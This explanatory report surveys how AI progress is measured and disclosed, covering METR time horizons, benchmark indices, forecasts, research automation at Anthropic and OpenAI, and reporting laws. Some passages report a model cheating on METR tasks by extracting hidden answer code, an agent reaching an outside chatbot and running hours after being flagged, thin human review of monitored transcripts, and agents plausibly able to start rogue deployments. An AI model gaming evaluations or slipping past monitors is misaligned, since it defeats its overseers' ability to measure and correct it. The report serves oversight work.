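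The map is only as accurate as the experts' understanding of which milestones depend on which. In the 1970s, many experts might have said that a computer would need general reasoning to beat the world chess champion. The computer that did so in 1997 relied on searching through moves very quickly and could do little else. Drawing the map at least makes such mistakes visible, because if a milestone arrives without its supposed precondition, the arrow between them is wrong.

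### What AI researchers named

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and asked which milestones might show that AI was starting to speed up AI research. Eleven of the researchers worked, or had worked, at frontier AI companies. The counts in the table come from the study, and the last column applies the criteria above.

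| Milestone | Interviews | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Better coding, including longer tasks | 8 | yes, with independent tests |
| Demonstrations, such as a new algorithm or a model trained by AI alone | 5 | if the developer publishes enough detail |
| Companies no longer needing researchers | 3 | partly, but late |
| A large productivity gain for researchers, such as tenfold | 3 | only with the developer's data |
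| Developers keeping their best models for internal use | 2 | rarely, unless someone discloses it |

Some answers named milestones specific enough to test. A professor in China suggested writing 10,000 lines of code without an error, since a model that could do that could rewrite most of PyTorch, a software library widely used in AI research. A PhD student suggested an AI system proposing a new approach to post-training and showing that it works on a model with about 30 billion parameters.

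Fifteen of the researchers distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. One wanted to see models get better at judging ideas in fields they had not trained on. METR, the testing organisation, ran a similar test in 2026, asking models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff did not consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. An analyst tracking only the coding milestone would have missed this weakness.

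The counts show which milestones interviewees thought of, but not which ones underpin others, because the study did not map those relationships. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and did not choose them at random. METR had published its chart of task lengths about five months before the interviews, which may partly explain why interviewees mentioned coding and longer tasks so often.

Field and colleagues also heard from a forecasting researcher that making a threshold more concrete moves it further from the danger it stands for. For example, the threshold "AI improves itself" describes the danger, but people will disagree about when it was crossed. Everyone can agree on the day a model scored 90% on a coding test, though that score may indicate very little about the danger.

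### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the most prominent attempt to solve this problem. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon can do many tasks that take a person two hours, and it usually finishes them several times faster.

METR starts with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark. It pays skilled people to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person two hours and another eight counts as four hours. If METR has no reliable human time for a task, it uses someone's estimate. In January 2026 it expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228 (METR, 2026). Only 31 of the 228 take eight hours or more, and METR had human times for five of those.

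Each model then attempts every task several times, using a harness, the software that manages its tools, memory and attempts. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the task length, *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the *h* and β that best fit the model's results. It gives less weight to tasks from larger families of similar tasks, so each task in a family of 16 counts a quarter as much as a task on its own.

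When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50%. The 80% horizon follows from the same curve:

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β)

The two readings can be far apart. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR found a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes but an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes. These figures imply a β of about 0.6, which puts the model's chance of success at 66% on a four-hour task and 33% on a 40-hour one. Someone who wants to know whether a model could ever complete a dangerous project may care about the 50% reading, but an employer deciding whether to leave a model unsupervised would want the 80% reading or something stricter.

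A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks at its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From horizons to a doubling time

The doubling time is how long the horizon of the best models takes to double. Between any two models it is:

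doubling time = time between releases / log₂(later horizon / earlier horizon)

GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes when OpenAI released it in March 2023. Thirty-five months later, Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, about 205 times as long. That is 7.7 doublings, or one every 4.6 months. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons of all the leading models, which makes the result less dependent on any one of them.

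The estimated doubling time still depends heavily on the starting date. METR's January results give 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Starting from a horizon of 12 hours, another year of growth at the slowest rate would produce a horizon of about 44 hours, roughly a working week, while the fastest rate would produce one of about 206 hours, or more than five working weeks.

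The trend is more robust than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, allowed for errors in the human times, including people's failed attempts. The horizons changed by as much as a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. This makes sense because an error that doubles every horizon leaves the doubling time unchanged. The analysis couldn't rule out an error that grows with task length, as might happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people.

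A tenfold increase in time horizon doesn't always represent the same improvement in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For AI, 30-minute tasks were hardly any harder than two-minute tasks, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the growth after GPT-4 was therefore less impressive than it looked. But this can't explain the later rise in the best horizon, from about one hour in February 2025 to 12 hours a year later.

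### The 16-hour ceiling

On 8 May 2026, METR began warning that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The same day, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon it estimated at 16 hours or more. None of the tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, so there is little evidence about the task length at which a very capable model's success rate falls to 50%.

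Readings somewhat below the ceiling are uncertain too. In March METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, cutting recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. It also found that leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over seven. In another test, the model's 50% horizon would, paradoxically, have fallen to nine hours if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

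GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) tested in June, added the problem of cheating. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
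|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI supplied those scores and had the right to review METR's account before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

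METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America, the update adds open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. It finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, while models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. The longer tasks should allow METR to measure longer horizons, but the 16-hour warning applies to every earlier reading in this section.

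### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is one score per model that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks together. A simple average wouldn't work, because different models take different tests and a score of 70% may be excellent on one and poor on another. Epoch AI instead estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark at the same time, using another logistic curve:

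expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model is expected to score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. A benchmark's slope measures how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones.

Overlapping tests make it possible to compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose every slope is 1, and model A scores 88% on an easy test and 50% on a medium one. Under the formula, A's capability equals the medium test's difficulty and is two units above the easy test's. Model B doesn't take the easy test but scores 88% on the medium one and 50% on a hard one. Its capability is therefore two units above A's and equal to the hard test's difficulty. If model C takes only the hard test and scores 88%, its capability is two units above B's and so four above A's, although A and C have no test in common.

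Epoch AI then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, gets 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, gets 150. Differences between scores are more meaningful than ratios because the zero point is arbitrary, so it makes no sense to call GPT-5 15% more capable. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the frontier advances by the gap between those two models roughly every 17 months.

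The index can keep rising after individual benchmarks become too easy, if harder ones replace them and enough models take both. But it inherits the benchmarks' bias towards questions with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies partly on Anthropic's own version of the index. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language account of the assessment, reports METR's warning that this version covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement.

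### What the two measures can warn of

| | Time horizon | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | hours of skilled human work | points on an arbitrary scale |
| Delay after release | at least one or two weeks of testing, and METR skips some models | until enough benchmark scores exist |
| Limit at the top | too few very long tasks | too few hard benchmarks |
| Best suited to warning that | models can handle longer software projects alone | general progress is speeding up or slowing |
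| Main weakness | says little about messy work | can hide a sharp gain in one skill |

Time horizons are more clearly connected to dangers than the ECI is, because automating research and carrying out a cyberattack both require long stretches of technical work. The ECI is better for checking whether a surprising result on one test reflects a wider change. However, if a model suddenly improved only at hacking, its scores would rise on just a few benchmarks and the index would hardly move, so a government worried about cyberattacks would need separate tests of hacking.

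Neither measure shows whether a model will follow instructions, and neither covers unreleased models unless the developer cooperates.

Both measures can overstate what models do at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded at 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Their 50% horizon on this work is therefore probably two or three hours, whereas Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours on METR's tasks eight months earlier.

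Some of this gap comes from definitions. METR's tasks are self-contained, and the people it times are new to them, so they take longer than an employee who already knows the project would. But Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is also much messier than a benchmark, and that extrapolating from METR's chart greatly overestimates what AI can do in a company. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than such extrapolations predict.

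OpenAI's figures support Naam more clearly on the level of time horizons than on their trend. Fitting METR's curve to the two success rates for March, 23% and 13%, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, compared with about two hours and 15 minutes in October. This is a doubling every five months, not much slower than METR's own trend. The 80% horizon barely changes on the same rough fit, which is consistent with Naam's complaint. Two success rates per month are too few to settle this, but they suggest that models are succeeding at longer tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

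### How dated forecasts have fared

Forecasters have made large errors in both directions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, asked whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts gave this an 8.6% chance on average, and superforecasters, who have strong records of accurate prediction, gave it 2.3%. An OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard in the summer of 2025.

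*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, overestimated the pace of progress, at least at first. It described AI systems taking over AI research and becoming far more capable than people during 2027. In the comments on a forum thread by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, one reader compared the scenario with results on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems. The best score was about 64% when the scenario was published and had to reach 85% by the end of August to match it. In August it was about 75%.

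Such a result can be expressed as a pace, which is actual progress divided by predicted progress. SWE-bench scores had risen by 11 points instead of the predicted 21, a pace of 52%. When the forecasters graded their scenario's predictions across several measures, they estimated the overall pace at about 65%, and in a later grading at about 75%.

To turn a pace into a date, they divide the time the scenario allowed by the pace, much as the earned schedule formula does for a building site. An event the scenario set for the end of 2027 was 33 months away when the scenario came out. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would take 51 months and arrive in about July 2029. At 75%, it would take 44 months and arrive in about December 2028. A change of ten percentage points in the grade therefore moves the date by seven months. Assuming a constant pace is even harder to justify here than on a building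 site, because in the scenario AI makes progress accelerate.

The scenario's prediction for the 80% time horizon was less accurate. Another reader in the same thread observed that one of the scenario's curves reached four hours by the end of 2025. Opus 4.6, released a few weeks after that date, had an 80% time horizon of about 70 minutes.

On another measure, AI progress may now be ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier rate, mostly because of AI, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The commentator thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts this several months ahead of the scenario. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. The estimate is hard to check because, according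 to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The forecast that was overtaken fastest was for a narrower skill. Models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets safety researchers read it. A research group used data up to April 2026 to forecast how long a task models could do without writing out any reasoning. Its median forecast was that the 50% horizon could exceed seven minutes by 2028, and it expected 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports the group's test of a model released that September, about five months after the forecast's data ended. The model's horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, already above the forecast for 2028, although the model came close to the limit of what the test could measure.

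Changes to a test can also determine whether a forecast was right. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 138 minutes on its old tasks and 214 minutes on its January 2026 tasks. A forecast that no model would pass three hours by September 2025 would therefore have been right on the old tasks but wrong on the new ones. Each version of a forecast should be recorded with its date, the predicted value and the version of the test it refers to.

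One researcher in the 2025 interviews named a 40-hour horizon as a milestone and thought it might be five doublings away. He assumed a doubling every four months, which would put the milestone in spring 2027. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 was less than two doublings short, so the same trend would have brought the date forward to about September 2026. METR's tasks at the time could not have confirmed that a model had reached 40 hours, because that is far above their 16-hour ceiling.

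*METR Time Horizons*, another forecast from early 2026, estimated that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year and predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. It expected the slowdown once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing, because developers could then no longer expand that phase much faster than the rest of training. METR found in November that growth was still exponential, with no sign of a slowdown yet, but the forecast covers another year.

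## What developers disclose and what the law requires

A developer's staff may use a model for weeks or months before the company releases it or publishes its test scores. This delay shortens every warning based on public results, and some harm can happen before those results appear. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, note that the year's incidents in which developers lost control of AI agents all began with internal deployment.

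### How long the gap lasts

Developers rarely publish the date when staff started using a model, so outsiders have to work from other dates. Most of their results are minimums or ranges.

| Model | Earliest dated evidence | Released, or last known to be unreleased | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | held back from February 2026 | released in June | about 4 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI had assessed its cyber capability by 7 August | released on 3 September | at least 27 days |
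| OpenAI's unnamed mathematics model | used by 10 September | unreleased on 6 October | at least 26 days |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | finished training in July | unreleased on 5 November | 97–127 days so far |
| Anthropic's "Model 3" | finished training in August or September | unreleased on 5 November | 36–96 days so far |

The Mythos dates come from Amodei. Outsiders had some information before June, because Anthropic published a document on a preview version in April and METR estimated its time horizon in May. The mathematics model is the one behind OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. It was still unreleased in October, according to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026).

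The dates for Models 2 and 3 come from The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, an account of METR's November assessment of Anthropic. These dates mark when training ended, and staff may have started using the models later. The article also mentions a Model 4, which finished training in September or October.

The gap between released and unreleased models can also distort an outsider's view of the trend. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at released models could argue that Mythos was a single step up and that progress was otherwise no faster than before. Including unreleased models, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At twice the earlier rate, keeping a model unreleased for four months conceals as much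 progress as used to take eight months.

### Thresholds and system cards

Developers publish most of their safety evidence in system cards, which describe a model's test results and safeguards and usually come out when the model is released. Their safety frameworks set thresholds at which a capability calls for stronger protection. OpenAI's framework has two such levels for cyber capability, High and Critical. On 5 February 2026, its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* treated that model as High. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first Critical model.

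OpenAI applied the High label in February as a precaution, when it was no longer willing to rule the capability out, so the seven months from High to Critical don't measure how fast the capability grew. OpenAI also wrote the definitions and decided when a model met them. Outside testers contribute to system cards, as Apollo Research did with alignment tests for Astra's, but they don't decide the designation.

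The public learned of the Critical designation two days before release. OpenAI had said on 7 August, 27 days before release, that the designation might apply. Twenty-seven days is enough time for a company to patch some of its systems but not for a government to pass a law.

Outsiders would get more warning if developers' safety frameworks specified in advance exactly which result would trigger which response, but few do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria. Among other things, they checked whether the frameworks paired thresholds for risk indicators with thresholds for safeguards, as Campos and colleagues recommend.

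Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. On risk analysis, which includes risk indicators, the median was 17%, and a developer that matched the best practice of its peers on every point would still have scored only 39%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition, or wrote that they "may consider" a pause, so an outsider can't predict from the wording what the company will do.

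Stelling and colleagues work with SaferAI, whose staff helped write the standard on which the scores are based, so a developer with a different but sensible approach could score badly. They assessed written commitments rather than conduct. Several frameworks have changed since then, and Anthropic's was on version 3.4 by July 2026. They found that some earlier revisions had weakened commitments without explanation, so a monitor should keep dated copies of frameworks, as it does of forecasts.

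### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic sorts its research and development work into six levels of automation, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level called "AI leads", agents complete most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve. Pistillo and colleagues report that the share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at or above the next level down, "AI collaborates", where agents do large pieces under close direction. Anthropic found no category of work in which Claude was fully autonomous. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and a model may misjudge how much help a similar model needed.

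thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to automating it fully by the end of that year. The February and August figures fit very different paths. If the share gains another 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach 51% in February 2027. If the odds, meaning the share that AI leads divided by the rest, keep multiplying by 35 every six months, it will reach 92% by the same date.

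*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by the research organisation RAND, suggests that planners rethink their longer timelines once AI has substantially automated more than 50% of AI research. In August, Anthropic was about halfway to that threshold if only "AI leads" counts as substantial automation, but had already passed it if "AI collaborates" counts too. A government that adopted this trigger without settling the definition would still have to debate it when it needed to act.

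More broadly, RAND's review finds that forecasters lack continuous, real-time information about what models can do. According to the review, annual assessments would be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s. It recommends following several imperfect indicators at once, and that developers record research automation in a standard format they could share if necessary. Language models drafted most of the review under the direction of researchers, who checked and revised it. It dates from early 2026, before Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing regular figures on research automation. Those figures help, but they arrive months apart and each company chooses its own measures.

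OpenAI published its figures in September and again on 18 November. The November report covers spending, working time and staff opinion, as well as the success rates on real research tasks described earlier. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the median researcher spent $2,400 a day on agents in October, up from $1,500 in September. The heaviest tenth of users each spent at least about $23,000 a day. OpenAI calculated these sums at the prices it charges customers, so they measure usage rather than the company's costs. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that each researcher's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 working days every day, 11 times as much as in May.

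OpenAI acknowledges that heavy use of agents doesn't establish that research is going faster. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching over a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate, which would alter the average success rate even if the models had stayed the same.

Staff accounts of where ideas came from may be the most telling part of the report. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers working on post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. These are a few people's recollections,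 but they concern coming up with ideas, a skill that many of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues expected to be harder for AI.

OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the report. That rate, which OpenAI measured itself, is 17% higher than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds for the industry's best models. Anthropic's near-doubling compares Anthropic with its own past, so the two figures don't show that Anthropic has sped up more than OpenAI.

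### What METR could check at Anthropic

METR has examined Anthropic's claims about research automation three times in 2026. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, on a subject that METR's earlier research had shown people judge poorly.

METR's other two publications appeared on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up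 research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, it gave a central estimate of just under two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public wording was defensible, but it left readers thinking that the company was further from doubling its research speed than it was.

For the wider assessment, METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying current and historical data from Anthropic, and held about 15 interviews with staff. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so an outside analyst counting chips and buildings would have had no reason to expect a change of pace. METR also saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would take effect within a year, although its view changed several times as it received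 more data.

Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That sounds inconsistent with a mere doubling of progress, but it needn't be. By Amdahl's Law, a rule from computer engineering, if a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest doesn't change, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

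With *s* at 12, the overall speed-up is twofold when *p* is about 55%. The remaining 45% might, for example, be time spent waiting for experiments to finish. The staff may also be overestimating, as METR warned in May.

Few outsiders can test any of this because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, which originally ran to about 100 pages. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them because the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up too. Other developers probably would read such details closely, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. According to its *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for this work, though developers give it access to models and free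 use of them.

METR has also published a Frontier Risk Report covering February and March 2026. The report concluded that AI agents at the developers plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. It came out on 19 May, seven weeks after that period ended.

### Handing over review and decisions

Amdahl's Law also helps explain why developers might give AI more authority. Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond. If nobody had to respond, the same sessions could finish five times as fast. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research call the gradual transfer of AI research to AI agents a "handoff". They divide it into doing the research, reviewing it, and making decisions about it.

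They judge that developers have handed nearly all of the work itself to agents, and that people now review very little of what the agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People read about 50 a week, at most one in a million of that total. These figures cover only the company's most-used internal platform.

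A tiny share isn't necessarily dangerous, since most transcripts are presumably harmless. The danger depends on how many of the harmful ones get through. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose planting known flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, and counting how many both the monitors and the human reviewers miss. American airport security already does something similar by projecting images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Apollo Research has tested automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI in this way, but no developer has published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

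Pistillo and colleagues would also measure how long people take to stop a problem. When an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot in September, the monitoring system raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A serious incident could also overwhelm the reviewers. At 50 transcripts a week, reviewers would take almost two years to clear 5,000 flags, although a company would surely find more reviewers in an emergency.

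Decisions are the least advanced part of handoff. Pistillo and colleagues write that the most consequential decisions remain under human control, and "AI leads" describes tasks that people still supervise and approve. This evidence doesn't support the claim in their summary that the rise to 26% means developers are increasingly handing over safety assessments and deployment decisions. Their worry about the quality of human control is better founded. In one trial, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour.

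They want the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to draw up a reporting standard. It would cover the flaw tests, review times, how much computing capacity agents can use without permission, and a list of decisions reserved for people. Apollo Research may gain work from rules that require outside testing, but the measures are specific enough for others to judge on their merits.

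### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already require developers to report some information, most of it to officials.

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notification | a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | two weeks after the developer meets the threshold or knows that it will | European Commission | a list of models with systemic risk |
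| SB 53, transparency report | release of a new model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | by the day of release | the public | the report, with any redactions |
| SB 53, internal use | a large developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally | every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | California's Office of Emergency Services | no individual summaries |
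| SB 53, incidents | a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, a suitable authority | an anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| RAISE Act, incidents | a safety incident at a large developer | 72 hours after the developer determines that it happened | an office in New York's Department of Financial Services | that office's annual report |

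The European rule could provide the earliest warning, because a developer normally knows how large a training run will be before it starts. But its threshold of 10²⁵ operations is now low. At the speed calculated earlier for one building in Abilene, a single training job would pass it in about a day and a half, and would pass California's threshold of 10²⁶ in 15 days. The Commission therefore learns from a notification that another large model is coming, but little about how capable it will be. The Act also mainly covers models that developers place on the European market, so a model kept for internal use may fall outside it.

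California's SB 53 comes closest to covering the internal-external gap. It requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to send the state a summary every three months of their assessments of the risks from internal use. If the gap were as short as Astra's 27 days, staff could start using a model just after one summary and the company could release it before the next. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, and California can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. It would be hard to show that a company had broken a promise only to "consider" a pause.

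New York's shorter deadline for incidents takes effect on 1 January 2027. Incident reports help officials respond to something that has already gone wrong, but they give no advance warning of it.

None of these duties requires a developer to state how much of its research AI carries out. That may change in California, where a state agency recommended on 16 November requiring developers to report measures of automation similar to those Anthropic publishes. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require safety frameworks nationally.

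### Embedded evaluators

In September, developers offered a form of access that could make outsiders less dependent on periodic reports. In an essay of 12 September, Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside the leading AI companies and named METR as a suitable candidate. Altman said he also supported giving independent evaluators access like an employee's. These evaluators could see a model when staff first use it, months before its system card appears.

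The arrangement still seems to be at an early stage. McCandlish wrote on 5 November that METR's assessment had begun well before the pledge and was separate from it. Later that month, Pistillo and colleagues wrote that companies and governments had "expressed interest" in embedded evaluation, which suggests that it had not yet produced results.

METR's experience indicates that the terms governing redaction and the scope of an assessment will matter. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR could disclose only that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR had also planned to verify how much computing capacity Anthropic devotes to safety, but that check was dropped partway through the assessment. An embedded evaluator working under the same terms might know about a dangerous model months before its release and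 be unable to tell the public why it was worried.

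## Whether capabilities really jump

An embedded evaluator could watch a model improve from week to week, but everyone else sees only occasional published scores, some of which rise very suddenly. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, the best score under standard conditions rose from 0.50% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. A gain like this, much larger than the earlier trend predicts, is a capability jump. Over the same months, however, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, stayed close to its trend. Both results can be right, because a score on one benchmark can rise sharply without a similar increase in ability.

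### Four things that look like a jump

| What happened | What outsiders can look for |
|---|---|
| Models became much better at many tasks at once | broad indices also rise above their trend |
| Models improved smoothly, but the test rewards only complete success | partial results, such as the number of steps completed, rise gradually |
| The tester changed the harness, the tasks or the budget | the same model scores differently before and after the change |
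| Models improved steadily inside a company, and outsiders saw only the last one | a large gain over the last released model, but a score near the trend for that date |

Suppose the best models gain one point a month and a developer releases nothing for six months. If its next model scores six points higher than its last, the score is on the trend line, even though it looks like a leap. If the developer finished that model three months before releasing it, the score will be three points below the line at release. Holding models back therefore can't by itself put a score above the trend. But it can hide an acceleration, and METR found one at Anthropic.

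### The debate on emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. It argued that nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models. If so, an outsider who correctly estimated the size of the next training run could still be surprised by what the model could do.

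In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps are produced by the scoring rule. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they replotted results using continuous measures, such as one based on the probability a model gives to the correct answer, and found mostly smooth curves. They accepted that some jumps could be real.

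Their argument is easiest to see in a task with 20 steps, where one mistake spoils the result. If a model gets each step right with the same probability, its chance of passing is that probability multiplied by itself 20 times:

| Accuracy per step | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |
| 99% | 82% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 80% to 90% increases the pass rate by 11 percentage points, while the smaller improvement from 90% to 98% increases it by 55.

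A strict threshold can produce an even sharper step. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a hidden score that grows with the logarithm of a model's scale *s*:

*z* = *a* log *s* + *b*

Suppose a model's hidden score is the base-10 logarithm of the number of operations used to train it, and a test reports a pass only if that score is above 25. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations fails and one trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ passes, although their hidden scores are almost the same, at about 24.95 and 25.04.

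One response is that what counts is whether a model passes. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) treats the dispute as partly about whether a model has mastered the task, which the mathematical form of the score can't settle. Passing matters for risk because an attacker who completes 19 of 20 necessary steps has not broken into the network.

The two positions are compatible and useful together for monitoring. The pass rate is more closely tied to harm, while accuracy per step gives more warning. Someone who had seen only pass rates of 1% and 12% would have little reason to expect 67% next, but could have calculated the effect of a few more points of accuracy from per-step figures of 80% and 90%. The calculation is less exact for real tasks, because models can notice and correct mistakes, but jumps are still easier to predict when testers publish partial results.

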